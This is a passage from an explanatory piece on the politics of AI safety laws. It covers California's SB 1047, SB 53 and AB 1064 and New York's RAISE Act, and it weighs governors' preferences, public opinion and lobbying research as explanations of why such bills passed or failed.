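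Public opinion doesn't fully explain the outcomes either. Klein said polls showed broad support for AI safety rules at the time of SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Child-safety groups helped defeat the federal ban but lost on AB 1064. Party politics mattered in Congress, where Republicans disagreed about overriding the states, but Democrats controlled California throughout.

The governors' preferences seem to matter more. Newsom stopped two bills and signed two, and Hochul decided the final form of the RAISE Act. That matches the finding that high-level officials are the most useful allies. But SB 53 also faced a divided industry, had union support and set weaker requirements than SB 1047, and six cases are too few to separate these four explanations. Even Garlick (2026), who has collected lobbying registrations from all 50 states, writes of interest groups in *Behind closed doors* that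 "we know little about how they influence legislation".

These were also unusually public fights, and money may matter more in quiet ones. Four political scientists who used the 98 issues wrote in Good Authority that business and citizens' groups did equally well when they faced opposition. Unopposed businesses often got what they asked for, such as money for Army helicopters, but policymakers mostly ignored unopposed citizens' groups. AI companies also lobby on data-centre permits, government contracts and tax. The safety groups have too few lobbyists to follow all of these issues, most of which have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the companies will often face no opposition.
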